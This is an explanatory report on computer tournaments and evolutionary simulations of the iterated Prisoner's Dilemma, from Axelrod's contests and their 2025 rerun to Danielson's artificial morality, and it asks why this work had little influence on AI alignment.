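# Why the computer simulations of morality of the 1990s had little influence on AI alignment

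## What were these simulations, and what was it hoped they would show?

From about 1980 to the early 2000s, a loose group of political scientists, biologists and philosophers studied cooperation and morality by writing small computer programs that played games against one another. Each program was judged only by its own score. The researchers wanted to find out when such programs would still cooperate, and whether the answer would help explain why people keep promises, return favours and punish cheats. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the work with two computer tournaments. In the 1990s several philosophers applied the method to ethics, and one of them, Peter Danielson, set out to use it to build moral robots. AI alignment, a much larger field that now tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, owes very little to these simulations.

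### The game

Most of this literature starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can stay silent or inform on the other, and has to choose without knowing what the other will do. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and informing counts as defecting. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* leaves out the prison story and states the payoffs as sums of money. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

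| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason correctly will get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Axelrod's example was two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

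Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, also gives the usual second condition, R > (S + T)/2, which ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. With these payoffs, players who took turns would average 2.5 each per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

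### What repetition changes

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did before, so a player who defects may face retaliation later. The threat of retaliation doesn't prevent defection if both players know which round is the last. No retaliation can follow the last round, so both defect in it. Then nothing a player does in the next-to-last round can affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This problem can be avoided by not fixing the number of rounds in advance. Instead, after every round the game continues for another with probability w, called the continuation probability.

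A player in such a game needs a strategy, which is a rule for what to do after every possible history of play. Two examples are "always defect" and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Here are three short matches, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

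| Match | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | C, C | C, C | C, C | 9, 9 |
| Tit for tat against always defect | C, D | D, D | D, D | 2, 7 |
| Tit for tat against tit for tat, with one slip | D, C | C, D | D, C | 10, 5 |

Against the constant defector, tit for tat loses the first round and then falls no further behind. The last row shows the effect of noise, a small chance that a mistake flips a player's intended move. The first player meant to cooperate in round 1 but defected by accident. Because each player copies the other's last move, the two then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 points a round each, until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

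Cooperation makes sense to an egoist facing tit for tat when the probability of another round, w, is at least 2/3. Cooperating throughout earns 3 in the first round, then 3 with probability w, then 3 with probability w², and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − w). Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperating does at least as well when w is 1/2 or more. Alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on, which sums to 5/(1 − w²), and cooperating throughout matches that only when w is at least 2/3.

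Axelrod proved in 1981 that only these two rivals need checking. If the other player uses tit for tat, no strategy scores higher than tit for tat, provided that w is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/3, which corresponds to a game that lasts only three rounds on average.

But if the other player always defects, the best reply is to always defect as well, however large w is, so a population of defectors is also stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) notes that the indefinitely repeated game has an immense number of equilibria (patterns of play in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy), and that not all of them lead to cooperation. The theorem doesn't show which of these a population would reach if its players started with a mix of different rules.

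### Why a tournament

Artificial intelligence researchers had long used checkers and chess as test problems, and Axelrod later credited their work with giving him the idea for how to approach that question. Chess programmers entered their programs in tournaments, where the programs were judged by their results against each other, whatever theory lay behind them. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in what he described as an event "much like a computer chess tournament". Each program played repeatedly against each of the others, and tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with the highest total score.

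Unlike in chess, one player's gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma need not be the other's loss, so a program can win a tournament without outscoring any opponent in a match. Suppose two copies of tit for tat and two programs that always defect each play ten rounds against each of the other three. A copy of tit for tat scores 30 points against the other copy and 9 against each defector, for a total of 48. A defector scores 14 against each copy of tit for tat and 10 against the other defector, for a total of 38. The copies of tit for tat finish ahead even though they lose every match against the defectors.

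An evolutionary simulation also lets the scores decide which strategies play next. If each strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to its total score, tit for tat grows in this example from half the population to about 56 percent. The computer then plays the games again with the new mixture, and repeats this for as many generations as the researcher chooses. Many versions add mutation, random changes that bring in strategies nobody submitted. The procedure can represent biological reproduction, but it can equally represent people who imitate whoever seems to be doing well or who find better habits by trial and error. The players therefore do not have to be clever or understand why they succeed.

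Axelrod called simulation a second-best technique wherever a proof is available, because a theorem is certain and shows the role of every parameter at once, while researchers running a simulation have to try values one by one. But often no proof is available, since populations of players who adapt to one another soon become too complicated to analyze mathematically, especially when mutation is included.

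Simulations can also expose weaknesses that a theorem does not show. In theory, grim trigger can sustain cooperation under less favourable conditions than any other strategy, because its threat is the most severe possible. But the threat works only on a player who knows about it. If an opponent occasionally defects as a test, or if the game has noise, grim trigger locks both sides into mutual defection, and it did poorly in the tournaments.

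### From cooperation to morality

Axelrod asked when cooperation would emerge "in a world of egoists without central authority". He concluded that it could do so without rationality, messages, trust, altruism or a government to enforce agreements. Philosophers recognised the problem from Thomas Hobbes, who had argued in 1651 that self-interested people need a sovereign to hold them to their agreements. Hobbes had also tried to answer a character he called the Foole, who claims that it is sometimes reasonable to break a promise once the other side has kept its part. The philosopher Gregory Kavka used the name "Reconciliation Project" for the many attempts since Plato to refute claims like the Foole's by showing that acting morally is in a person's own interest.

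Computer programs seemed to offer a new way to continue that project, because a program has no conscience unless somebody writes one in. If programs built only to score well came to cooperate anyway, perhaps one could explain morality, or even justify it, without assuming goodwill. Danielson, at least, assumed egoism for the sake of argument and did not claim that people are selfish. Selfish agents are the hardest case for an argument for cooperation, so one that works on them should work on anyone.

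People hoped these simulations would help explain how morality arose, justify it to an egoist, and engineer it in machines. They did not clearly separate these aims, which require quite different evidence.

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms aimed to give a causal explanation of the social contract. His *Preface to the Original Edition* (2014), reissued with the second edition, asks, "How can the existing implicit social contract have evolved?" rather than what contract rational people would agree to. Showing that morality is useful does not answer that question. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* illustrates this with religion. Someone may hold that religion's function is to serve as the opiate of the masses, but they have explained nothing until they show that this function helped to create religion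 and keep it going. An evolutionary simulation does offer a process, since useful rules spread because they score well. Historical and biological evidence is needed to establish whether that process actually operated among human beings.

Even a perfect explanation of a moral rule may not justify it to somebody who asks "why should I?" I may learn exactly how promise-keeping spread among my ancestors and still wonder why I should keep this promise today, when nobody would find out. The survival of a rule also doesn't show that it is a good one. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson found that almost any norm can become stable when enough members of a group are willing to punish offenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a puzzle for anyone hoping to derive ethics from evolution. Some rules also forbid bargains that both sides would welcome.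 For example, most people think it wrong to sell oneself into slavery, even if buyer and seller would both benefit.

The philosopher David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the main attempt to justify morality using game theory, also objected that tit for tat is merely prudent, and Danielson agreed. It cooperates because defecting would lead to a worse result later, and a player who follows it for that reason gives up nothing. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to become the kind of agent who cooperates with other cooperators even in a single round, where defecting would bring a better result. Danielson's programs were meant to test a version of that claim.

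In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson built programs that followed moral principles and outscored amoral competitors in tournaments. This was partly engineering, but the programs were mainly meant to show that an egoist has a reason to be moral, since the moral program wins. That link between morality and winning is less useful to an engineer, who wants a machine that behaves well. An assistant that tells the truth only while honesty raises its own score is a bad assistant, even if its success helps to answer an egoist. This difference matters for the later history because the people who went on to build AI systems wanted good behaviour and had no need to persuade egoists.

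The work of the 1990s grew from the tournaments of the 1980s. Axelrod published the tournament results in 1980 and his book in 1984. Danielson's *Artificial Morality* followed in 1992 and Skyrms's book in 1996. Danielson kept the tournament but changed the players, while Skyrms took up the evolutionary side. Danielson was still publishing simulations of cooperating agents in 2002. Many others also drew on Axelrod's work. By 2000, according to Axelrod, citations to his book were growing by more than 300 a year.

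### Alignment practice and toy environments

"Artificial morality" is Danielson's name for his project of writing moral principles as computer programs and testing them against amoral rivals. Machine ethics, a field named in the 2000s, studies more generally how to enable machines to make moral decisions. In this report, "alignment practice" means what developers do to make AI models behave as intended, mainly training them on human feedback and written principles, and testing the results.

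*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) places methods of putting morality into machines on a spectrum, from rules that programmers write by hand to behaviour that the system learns entirely from experience or data, without anyone stating a moral principle. The paper finds that most popular methods are close to one end or the other. It argues for mixtures, such as giving a learning program an extra internal reward for moral conduct in games much like Axelrod's. Danielson's robots belong near the hand-written end. Training on human feedback belongs near the learned end, though adding written principles moves it some way towards the middle.

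A toy environment is a small artificial setting built to isolate one feature of a larger problem. Examples include matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and grid worlds, in which a program learns to move around a board of squares. The hard question about any toy environment is whether its results transfer to other settings.

Axelrod defended simple models with the old army slogan "Keep it simple, stupid", arguing that when a simple model produces a surprise, researchers can know everything that went into it. He also called simulations a way of doing thought experiments, and said that they provide existence proofs, which show that certain assumptions can lead to a certain result. His example was the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which a family moves only if more than a third of its immediate neighbours are of a different type. Sharply segregated neighbourhoods form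 even though the families are fairly tolerant and start in random places. The model shows that mild preferences can produce segregation, but not that they did so in any particular city.

The tournaments likewise show that egoists can end up cooperating with the payoffs, number of rounds and opponents that were used. Axelrod warned that nobody can be completely confident a simulation's results will hold under other conditions until someone has a firm mathematical understanding of why it produced them.

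## What did Axelrod's tournaments find, and does the finding hold when they are run again?

Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. In 2025 a team recovered the programs from the second tournament, reran it thousands of times, and found that tit for tat still usually comes first. But it loses when players occasionally make mistakes, or when enough of the opponents come from outside Axelrod's original entrants.

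### Two wins

The first tournament had fourteen entries, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that cooperated half the time by chance. Every game lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get steadier scores. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each in a game, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. Tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, averaged 504 points a game.

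The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, not counting the last couple of moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs did well mainly because they earned about 600 points each time they met one another. One of the others, Joss, played like tit for tat except that it defected after 10 percent of its opponent's cooperative moves. When it played tit for tat, its first such defection, on move 6, led the two programs to retaliate back and forth. After a second, on move 25, both defected for the rest of the game, which Joss won by 241 points to 236.

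The order among the nice programs depended a lot on luck. They all scored about 600 points against each other, so their results against the other seven programs separated them. Two of those seven, which Axelrod called "kingmakers", mattered most. The more important one, Downing, estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after it cooperated and after it defected, and chose the move those estimates favoured. It started by assuming that its opponent was unresponsive, so it always defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat and the runner-up happened to reply in a way that pushed Downing's estimates towards cooperation. The other nice programs did not, and they scored badly against Downing.

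Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman reprint the full table of scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015). Against Downing, tit for tat got 597 points, the runner-up got 601, and no other nice program got more than 309. If Downing is removed and the remaining scores are averaged, the third-place entry wins with 509 points to tit for tat's 498. So tit for tat's first win depended on one opponent with badly chosen starting values.

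Rapoport and colleagues also tried a format in which the fifteen programs were divided into three groups of five and the winner of each group went to a final. They calculated the result for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30 percent and the program that had come sixth won 25 percent. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent. Nice programs therefore did well in both formats, at least against these opponents, but tit for tat in particular did not. The same paper points out that tit for tat comes last when programs are ranked by matches won. This is a weaker criticism, because a program can do well in this game without outscoring any opponent.

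Axelrod found three programs that would have won if anybody had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. He had mailed it to the contestants as a sample entry. Another was inspired by chess-playing software, and the third was Downing with more optimistic starting estimates. He concluded that even the experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive.

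Axelrod then circulated his results and invited new entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the second tournament, which had 62 entrants, most of them computer hobbyists. All of them could study the first tournament, and RANDOM brought the total to 63 programs. This time no program could know which round was the last, because the rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of ending the game. The median game under that rule is 200 moves long. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used the same five for every pair. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

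*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists five properties to which Axelrod credited tit for tat's two wins. The strategy was nice. It was provocable, answering every defection immediately, and forgiving, returning to cooperation as soon as the other player did. It was not envious, meaning it did not try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple enough for other players to understand.

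### What follows from the game itself

Axelrod's stability theorem does not depend on who entered his tournaments. Suppose your opponent plays tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies your last move. You are always in one of two situations, depending on whether it is about to cooperate or defect. The rest of the history makes no difference, so some best reply consists of just one instruction for each situation.

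If the instruction after cooperating is to cooperate, you cooperate forever. If it is to defect, you can then either keep defecting or return to cooperation. If you return, the same instruction applies and you defect again, so you alternate. The only rivals to constant cooperation are therefore constant defection and alternation that begins with a defection.

Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns R/(1 − w), where w is the probability of another move. Always defecting earns T + wP/(1 − w), which is no better if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns (T + wS)/(1 − w²), which is no better if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). With Axelrod's payoffs, the higher of these two thresholds is 2/3. The announced rules of the second tournament set w at 0.99654, well above that threshold.

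But a vast number of other strategies clear it too. Ken Binmore, in his review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, complained that game theorists had known this since the early 1950s, when several of them proved what they call the folk theorem. The theorem describes every outcome that an equilibrium of a repeated game can sustain. Roughly, if the players are likely enough to meet again, any pattern of play can be stable as long as it gives each player more than they would get while the other was punishing them, which in this game is 1 point a round.

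For example, two players might settle into a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, then the first defects while the second cooperates. The first averages about 3.7 points a round and the second averages 2. If either departs from the cycle, the other defects in every later round. Rebelling would therefore leave the second player with 1 point a round from then on instead of 2, so when w is close to 1, the second player does better by going along. Many other unfair cycles can be sustained in the same way.

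So tit for tat's stability is no reason to expect it to win. Axelrod gave a related result near the start of his book and called it "sad news". When w is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. The best reply to constant defection is to defect from the first round, while the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect, and no strategy can do both.

The game has many equilibria, so something else has to select one. Binmore credits Axelrod with making game theorists think of evolution as the way one is selected, but he disputes that it selects tit for tat. After the second tournament, Axelrod ran an evolutionary simulation with the 63 programs. Tit for tat was the most common survivor, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. Axelrod tried six starting mixtures, and tit for tat came first in five. When the economist Bruce Linster explored the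 possible starting mixtures systematically, it came first only about a quarter of the time.

Linster also replaced the 63 submitted programs with every strategy that a machine with at most two internal states can play. Each state fixes the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The 26 such strategies include tit for tat and the unforgiving grim trigger, or GRIM. GRIM made up more than half of the final population across a wide range of starting mixtures.

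GRIM finished near the bottom of the nice group in Axelrod's first tournament, with 473 points. It probably does so much better here partly because forgiving many of the two-state machines lowers a player's score. One such machine alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever its opponent does. Tit for tat cooperates every time this machine defects, and averages 2.5 points a round. GRIM defects in every round after the machine's first defection, and averages 3.

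Nobody would submit most of those 26 machines, so they seem no better a model of the world than Axelrod's entrants were. But to show that forgiveness is not a general rule, Binmore needs only one reasonable-looking starting population in which an unforgiving strategy wins.

He also discusses a more radical objection from John Nachbar, who noticed that Axelrod's evolutionary simulation used games of fixed length. Constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome in such games, so cooperation should have collapsed if every possible strategy had been present. The fixed length made little difference, because none of the 63 programs exploited the final rounds. Linster got similar results with no final round.

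### Running the second tournament again

Nobody can rerun the first tournament. Vincent Knight (2025), in a blog post also called *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recalls that he asked Axelrod for the code and Axelrod no longer had it. The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives on a University of Michigan web page, but the program that ran the final tournament is lost.

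Knight and colleagues changed the old code only as much as modern compilers required. They wrote an interface so that Axelrod-Python, a current software library for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, could call the original functions directly. The code is the only remaining description of several entries, so anyone who rewrote them without it would have had to guess how they worked. The published account gives only four of the five game lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308), so the team calculated the fifth, 156, from the reported average.

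Some of the programs make random choices, so the result of a single tournament depends partly on chance. Axelrod played each pairing only five times. Knight and colleagues ran the whole tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, listed as k42r in the code, won about 31 percent. Their average scores were 2.878 and 2.861 points a round. With different random numbers, another program would have had a better than one in three chance of winning, and people might now be drawing lessons from that program instead.

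K42r usually behaves much like tit for tat, but has extra rules for escaping from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative. It came third in the original tournament.

The rest of the ranking held up fairly well. Forty of the 63 programs changed places, mostly by one to three positions, and the same program came last. The main exception near the top was Champion, by Danny Champion, which fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for ten moves, then plays tit for tat for fifteen. After that it defects only if the opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60 percent of the time, and a random draw also favors defection. Knight and colleagues found that the code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start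 of a match, so the total from one match could carry over into the next and make an uncooperative opponent appear cooperative.

They fixed the bug before running their tournaments. It is unclear whether the bug affected Axelrod's original result. It would have had no effect if he ran each match separately, and he may have used a slightly different version of the program.

The reproduction also shows in much more detail how the opponents played. On average, programs cooperated on 75 percent of their moves, and only those in the bottom 14 percent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The leading programs cooperated with one another almost perfectly. Knight and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The second tournament is therefore weaker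 confirmation of the first than it looks.

### New opponents and mistakes

To see how much the choice of entrants mattered, Knight and colleagues worked out what would have happened if Axelrod had received one to four more submissions. They drew these from 209 other strategies in the library and covered every possible combination, almost 79 million tournaments in all.

| Newcomers added to the original 63 | Tit for tat wins | K42r wins |
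|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

In his blog post, Knight argues that tit for tat keeps winning because the field suits it so well, and a handful of newcomers can't change that. "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake," he writes. The results of larger changes to the tournament support his view.

The team next added 1 percent noise, which means about three mistakes between the two players in a game of 151 rounds. Each mistake can set off the kind of retaliation that ruined the match with Joss. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit for tat lost its lead. K42r, which has rules for ending such retaliation, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues admit that this test is a little unfair, because the entrants would have written different programs if they had known that mistakes were possible.

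Finally, they put all 272 strategies into one tournament without noise. K42r was the best of Axelrod's entrants, in sixteenth place. Eleven of the top sixteen were strategies that Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had produced by machine learning in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Most came from a procedure that kept the best 10 of 40 candidates, varied them, and repeated this for up to 500 generations. The overall winner is a table with 64 entries, one reply for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves.

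These strategies had an advantage, however, because Harper and colleagues had trained them against more than 170 opponents from the same library that supplied most of the 272. They won in a field full of their training partners, much as tit for tat had won in a field full of programs written with it in mind. Some of Axelrod's more elaborate entries also did better in the large field once there was noise. The best of them came fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent.

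### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which seemed to show that tit for tat was too cooperative. Such a strategy lets one player impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate one ensures that the player's gains are a fixed multiple of the other player's, with both measured from the 1 point a round that each gets from mutual defection.

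In this example, the multiple is three. The strategy's probability of cooperating, shown in the final column, depends only on the last round.

| Last round (own move first) | Own points minus 1 | Other's points minus 1 | Own gain minus three times other's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
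| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities come from the fourth column. The strategy switches to defecting with probability 4/26 after mutual cooperation and 13/26 after being exploited. After exploiting the other player, it switches back to cooperating with probability 7/26. In a long game, switches in the two directions must balance, because a player cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. The fourth column must therefore average to zero, which means that the strategy's gain is three times the other player's. Against a player who always cooperates, the strategy gets about 3.7 points a round and the other player gets about 1.9.

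This works very well in a single match. But when two such extortioners meet, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Each then gets 1 point a round, as if both had always defected.

In the tournament that Harper and colleagues ran with 176 strategies, three extortionate strategies each beat roughly 150 of their 175 opponents, but none ranked in the top fifteen by score. The highest-scoring strategy won only about 48 matches. Tit for tat, which never wins a match, didn't come first in any of the 50,000 repetitions. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, suggest that extortioners rank low because they try to exploit everybody and lack the memory needed to return to mutual cooperation with a strong opponent.

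The family also has generous members, which forgive some defections. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a small 2012 tournament of zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's 63, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and k42r second. Generous tit for tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, came third, and tit for tat came fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

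### Axelrod's advice

Axelrod's *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) presented the first tournament as a "primer" on how to play the game effectively, and his book offered four suggestions to anyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glynatsi and colleagues tested those suggestions against a much wider range of opponents. They repeatedly drew a random selection from 195 strategies and entered it in four tournaments: one standard, one with noise, one in which each round could be the last, and one with both. They ran 45,600 tournaments in all. No strategy did well in every type, but the successful ones had enough in common for the researchers to revise Axelrod's list.

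| Axelrod's suggestions | Revised principles |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Do not be the first to defect | Be nice if there is no noise or the games are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Reciprocate both, but be quick to retaliate in short games and generous when there is noise |
| Do not be too clever | It is fine to be clever |
| | Adapt to the field, and cooperate about as much as the others do |

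Axelrod's advice to be nice and to reciprocate still holds, with conditions. The best trained strategies never defect first, and they cooperate fully with other strong players. They depart from his advice by exploiting weak players, which is where envy and cleverness matter. The last principle reflects the finding that in most types of tournament the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average player. That principle is hard to follow without knowing the other players beforehand.

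None of this affects the theorem, which holds whatever other strategies are entered. Reciprocity did do best among entrants that were mostly willing to cooperate, and it usually does so again in the reruns. It was a mistake to turn that result into general advice on how to play, and Axelrod's own "sad news" should have discouraged it. The revised principles may be no more general, because they describe what worked against 195 strategies that researchers happened to publish or volunteers happened to contribute. Knight puts the number of possible strategies at around 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰.

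## What evolved when programs were left to compete over generations?

Four kinds of behaviour that look moral evolved in these simulations: reciprocity, forgiveness, a norm against cheating, and the equal division of a cake. Reciprocity and forgiveness still evolved fairly reliably when other researchers changed the models, but the norm against cheating did not. Equal division depended on who bargains with whom.

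### Scoring, copying and varying

An evolutionary simulation plays the strategies in a population against one another, copies the high scorers into the next generation, and often mutates a few of the copies.

The replicator equation describes the scoring and copying, without mutation, in a population so large that luck averages out. If xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average score, and F is the average score of the whole population, then

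dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F)

A strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy scores above average and shrinks when it scores below. If generations don't overlap, the new share is the old share multiplied by fᵢ/F, the strategy's score divided by the average score. Here is one generation of ten-round games with Axelrod's payoffs.

| Strategy | Share now | Average score | Share in the next generation |
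|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20% | 15.0 | 16.3% |
| Tit for tat | 30% | 19.5 | 31.7% |
| Always defect | 50% | 19.2 | 52.0% |

Tit for tat and constant defection both score above the population's average of 18.45, so both grow at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. But as the unconditional cooperators dwindle, the defectors have fewer of them to exploit. One generation later the defectors still score just above the average, but in the generation after that they score 16.7 against an average of 17.2. From then on they decline until they are gone.

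The outcome depends heavily on the starting mixture of strategies. In these games, if the population contains only tit for tat and constant defection, tit for tat spreads when its initial share is above 1/17 and dies out when it is below.

Once the defectors are gone, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same, so their shares stay constant under the equation. In a finite population, the shares can still change by chance. If unconditional cooperators drift above 4/9 of the population, a few defectors can invade again. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) shows this in a simulated population of 20.

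The equation cannot introduce new strategies either, because a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. The result therefore depends on which strategies the modeller includes. The three in the table are a biased selection, since two of them cooperate with cooperators and only one doesn't. When García and Traulsen added all the other strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, somewhat less cooperation evolved.

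### Strategies with seventy genes

Axelrod wanted to know whether evolution could find good strategies without help from the people who had entered his tournaments. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), he used the genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland had modelled on biological reproduction.

Each strategy in this study chooses its move based on the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C or D, gives the move for each history. Six more letters record what the player assumes happened in the three rounds before the game began. That makes 70 "genes" and about 10²¹ possible strings, too many to try one by one.

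Axelrod started each run with 20 random strings. Each string played 151 rounds against each of eight entries from the second tournament, but did not play the other strings. He had chosen those eight because a program's scores against them predicted its result in the full tournament almost perfectly. An average string then got one mating, a string one standard deviation above average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none. To make two offspring, the computer cut the parents' strings, swapped the pieces, and occasionally flipped a letter. Axelrod repeated this for 50 generations and ran the whole experiment 40 times.

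In most runs the strings came to behave much like tit for tat, and 95 percent of the time they made the same choice it would have made. Without being programmed to, they kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, retaliated against an unprovoked defection, and went back to cooperating once the other player did.

In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the typical string did substantially better than tit for tat. These strings were not nice, since they defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and chose their later moves based on the opponent's response. They exploited the one opponent that could be exploited and returned to cooperating with most of the others. No human entrant had managed this. Axelrod had not expected evolution to improve much on tit for tat, and he would have missed this result if he had run the simulation only a few times. Most populations settled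 into reciprocity early and stayed there, because defecting on the first move lowers the score of a string that cannot make good use of the opponent's response.

Axelrod doubted that the exploiters would do well elsewhere. Their eight opponents stayed the same however badly they scored, whereas in an evolving population the exploited opponent would become rarer and the exploiters would lose their advantage. He also ran ten simulations in which the strings played only each other. Cooperation fell at first, since defection is the best reply to players that don't respond to what others do. After ten or twenty generations, some strings began to reciprocate, did well with one another, and spread.

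Later work supports the finding that reciprocity can emerge from a random start, but not that niceness comes with it. Hourigan and Eck, in *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness"*, evolved cooperation from random strategies but found that niceness was unstable unless something in the environment selected for it. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, evolved strategies that cooperate with some probability after each outcome. Their populations ended in either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones, and how much the players could remember.

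### Mistakes and forgiveness

The Viennese mathematician Karl Sigmund and his former graduate student Martin Nowak included mistakes in their simulations from the start, whereas Axelrod's strings never made any. In their 1992 paper *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, a strategy consists of two probabilities: that of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, and that of cooperating after the other player has defected. Tit for tat would be 1 and 0, but noise keeps the probabilities in every strategy slightly away from 0 and 1.

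One simulation began with 99 random strategies and one very close to tit for tat, and each strategy's share of the population changed according to its score. Strategies close to constant defection took over first by exploiting those that cooperated indiscriminately. When few strategies were left to exploit, the near-copy of tit for tat began to spread. It was then replaced by generous tit for tat, a more forgiving strategy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and also after about a third of the other player's defections.

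The figure of one third follows from Axelrod's payoffs. Suppose you are cooperating with a generous player and consider defecting once. You gain 2 points now, getting 5 instead of 3. If the other player retaliates, you lose 3 points in the next round, getting 0 instead of 3. A player who forgives with probability q retaliates with probability 1 − q, so your expected loss is 3(1 − q). You gain nothing on average by defecting if this loss is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. Generous tit for tat uses this maximum, forgiving as often as it can without inviting exploitation.

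In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund let strategies also depend on their own last move, and added mutation. Another simple rule, called win-stay, lose-shift, then did best. It repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and changes it if the move earned 0 or 1. The table shows what happens after the player listed first defects by mistake.

| Both players use | The mistake | Next round | Round after that |
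|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Generous tit for tat, if the second player forgives at once | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C |

Generous players take turns retaliating after a mistake, as copies of tit for tat do, but each time there is a one in three chance that the player cooperates instead, so on average only two retaliations follow a mistake. With win-stay, lose-shift, the player who defected by mistake earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

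Win-stay, lose-shift has a second, less morally attractive advantage. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by chance and making the population vulnerable to defectors, as they do when everyone plays tit for tat or its generous version.

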